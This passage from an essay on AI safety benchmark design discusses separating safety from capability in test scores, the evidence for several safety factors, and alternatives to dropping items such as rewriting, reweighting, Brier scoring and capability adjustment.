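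This is a good argument about who deserves credit for safety progress, but a much weaker one about whether a particular model is safe to use. A hospital choosing an AI assistant needs to know whether the model will warn about a dangerous drug combination, and patients don't care whether the warning came from better training in caution or better knowledge of pharmacology. Next year's model will probably do better, but that doesn't help a hospital choosing one now. The reduced score therefore suits claims about safety research, but deployment decisions also need the items that depend on capability.

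A builder can partly settle this before seeing any data by predicting how strongly the benchmark should correlate with capability. Widaman and colleagues describe an example from Westen and Rosenthal, who argued that a measure of social intelligence should correlate at about 0.50 with verbal IQ, 0.10 with extraversion, and −0.40 with the habit of reading hostility into other people's behavior. A correlation of zero with verbal IQ would count against such a measure. A builder who expects safe behavior to require some knowledge could likewise predict a capability correlation of, say, 0.30 and investigate results far from it in either direction.

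After dropping items, the builder can check whether the reduced benchmark still measures the same thing. Widaman and colleagues recommend comparing how the reduced and full versions relate to outside criteria. For a safety benchmark, these could be other safety tests or records of misbehavior in use. The comparison should adjust for capability. Otherwise, the reduced score could look worse only because the full score and the criterion both track capability.

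### More than one safety component

Safety-specific reliability treats everything stable in the total, apart from capability, as a single safety component. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found evidence against this assumption. They estimated the ability of 134 models on each of eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variance in these estimates, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%.

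The three factors are called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. AdvBench and a set of health questions define contextual harm. Refusal strictness correlates at 0.65 with contextual harm but is almost unrelated to truthfulness (0.01). HarmBench and SORRY-Bench are at one end of refusal strictness and OR-Bench-Hard, whose requests are harmless, is at the other. This explains why OR-Bench-Hard has correlations of −0.67 to −0.77 with the other two.

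The number three is uncertain, because some of their statistical criteria favored two factors, and they treat only "at least two" as a firm conclusion. They also fitted the factors without including a capability score. Ren and colleagues found that truthfulness benchmarks correlate highly with capability, so the truthfulness factor could partly be capability, which would leave less evidence for several kinds of safety. The negative correlations don't establish several kinds either, because a single tendency to refuse would produce them. But they do weaken a combined score. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard as scored, 25 well-chosen items reproduced the models' ranking with a correlation of 0.79. After they reversed OR-Bench-Hard, so that refusing raised the score on all three, the correlation was 0.96.

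Suppose a builder using the invented pool wrongly assumes a single component. Half of the 26 selected items actually measure refusal and the other half measure truthfulness, with the same loadings as before, and the two are unrelated. Because all the items still share capability but only half share each kind of safety, the total's correlation with capability is 0.36 instead of 0.30, and its correlation with each kind of safety is only 0.50. Splitting the test into two 13-item scores works better. Each score correlates at 0.74 with its own kind of safety and at 0.27 with capability, although its reliability is just 0.61.

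Zinbarg and colleagues give similar advice for questionnaires. If ordinary omega is high and hierarchical omega is low, the total mostly reflects several separate things, and people with very different profiles can get the same score. They recommend reporting two or more subscale scores in that case. They also say that a few items may not belong with the rest, in which case those items should be dropped.

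### Alternatives to dropping items

A builder who doesn't want to lose a topic can rewrite its items. If a model fails to warn about a drug combination because it doesn't know the danger, the new prompt can state the danger and test whether the model passes the warning on. This should lower the item's capability loading. The new item no longer tests whether the model knows about the danger, so the original may still belong in a separate score.

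Changing the scoring can have a similar effect without new items. Ren and colleagues point to the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a model's stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). A model that states 50% confidence and is right half the time scores 0.25. A model that states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time scores 0.09, a better score because the model is right more often. A calibration score rates the two models the same because it measures only how closely stated probabilities match the results.

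Reweighting keeps the items but counts some more than others. This is common in educational testing, where weights may reflect how important the content is, as Lee and Harris mention. Suppose the builder keeps the 60 items that remain after the cutoff of 0.20 and the removal of noise, and counts each safety-heavy item four times as much as a mixed one. The weighted total has a capability correlation of 0.29, a reliability of 0.83 and a correlation of 0.87 with the safety component. It meets the ceiling of 0.30 and is better on every measure than the 26 items, though it requires running 60 items instead of 26.

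The mathematically best weights would raise the correlation with the safety component to 0.89, but they would be negative for the capability-heavy items. A developer could then improve a model's score by making it respond unsafely to those items, so the builder should rule out negative weights. Positive weights would still depend on estimated safety loadings, and in this example ten items would provide more than half of the information about the safety component. If the loadings were estimated from a few dozen models, large differences in weight would partly reflect chance.

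One could also keep the whole benchmark and subtract from each model's total the part that its capability score predicts. In the invented pool, the adjusted total correlates at 0.91 with the safety component, higher than any selection or weighting considered here. But the adjustment requires a capability score for every model, and it removes any real connection between safety and capability. Ren and colleagues also doubt that people would keep making the adjustment. They report that early research on how well models cope with corrupted inputs proposed measures that controlled for capability, but later work drifted back to measures that correlate more with it. They prefer benchmarks with the control built into the design, which supports changing the items or their scoring.

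Reporting the full and reduced scores together requires no extra testing, because the reduced items are part of the full benchmark. The two scores serve different users, and if a model improves on the full score but not on the reduced one, the gain probably comes from the dropped items. But the difference between the two scores is a poor way to check this. In the invented pool, the full and 26-item totals correlate at 0.85, and their difference, once both are on the same scale, has a reliability of only 0.39. A separate total for the 54 dropped items that aren't noise-dominated has a reliability of 0.89, so the builder should report that instead of the difference.
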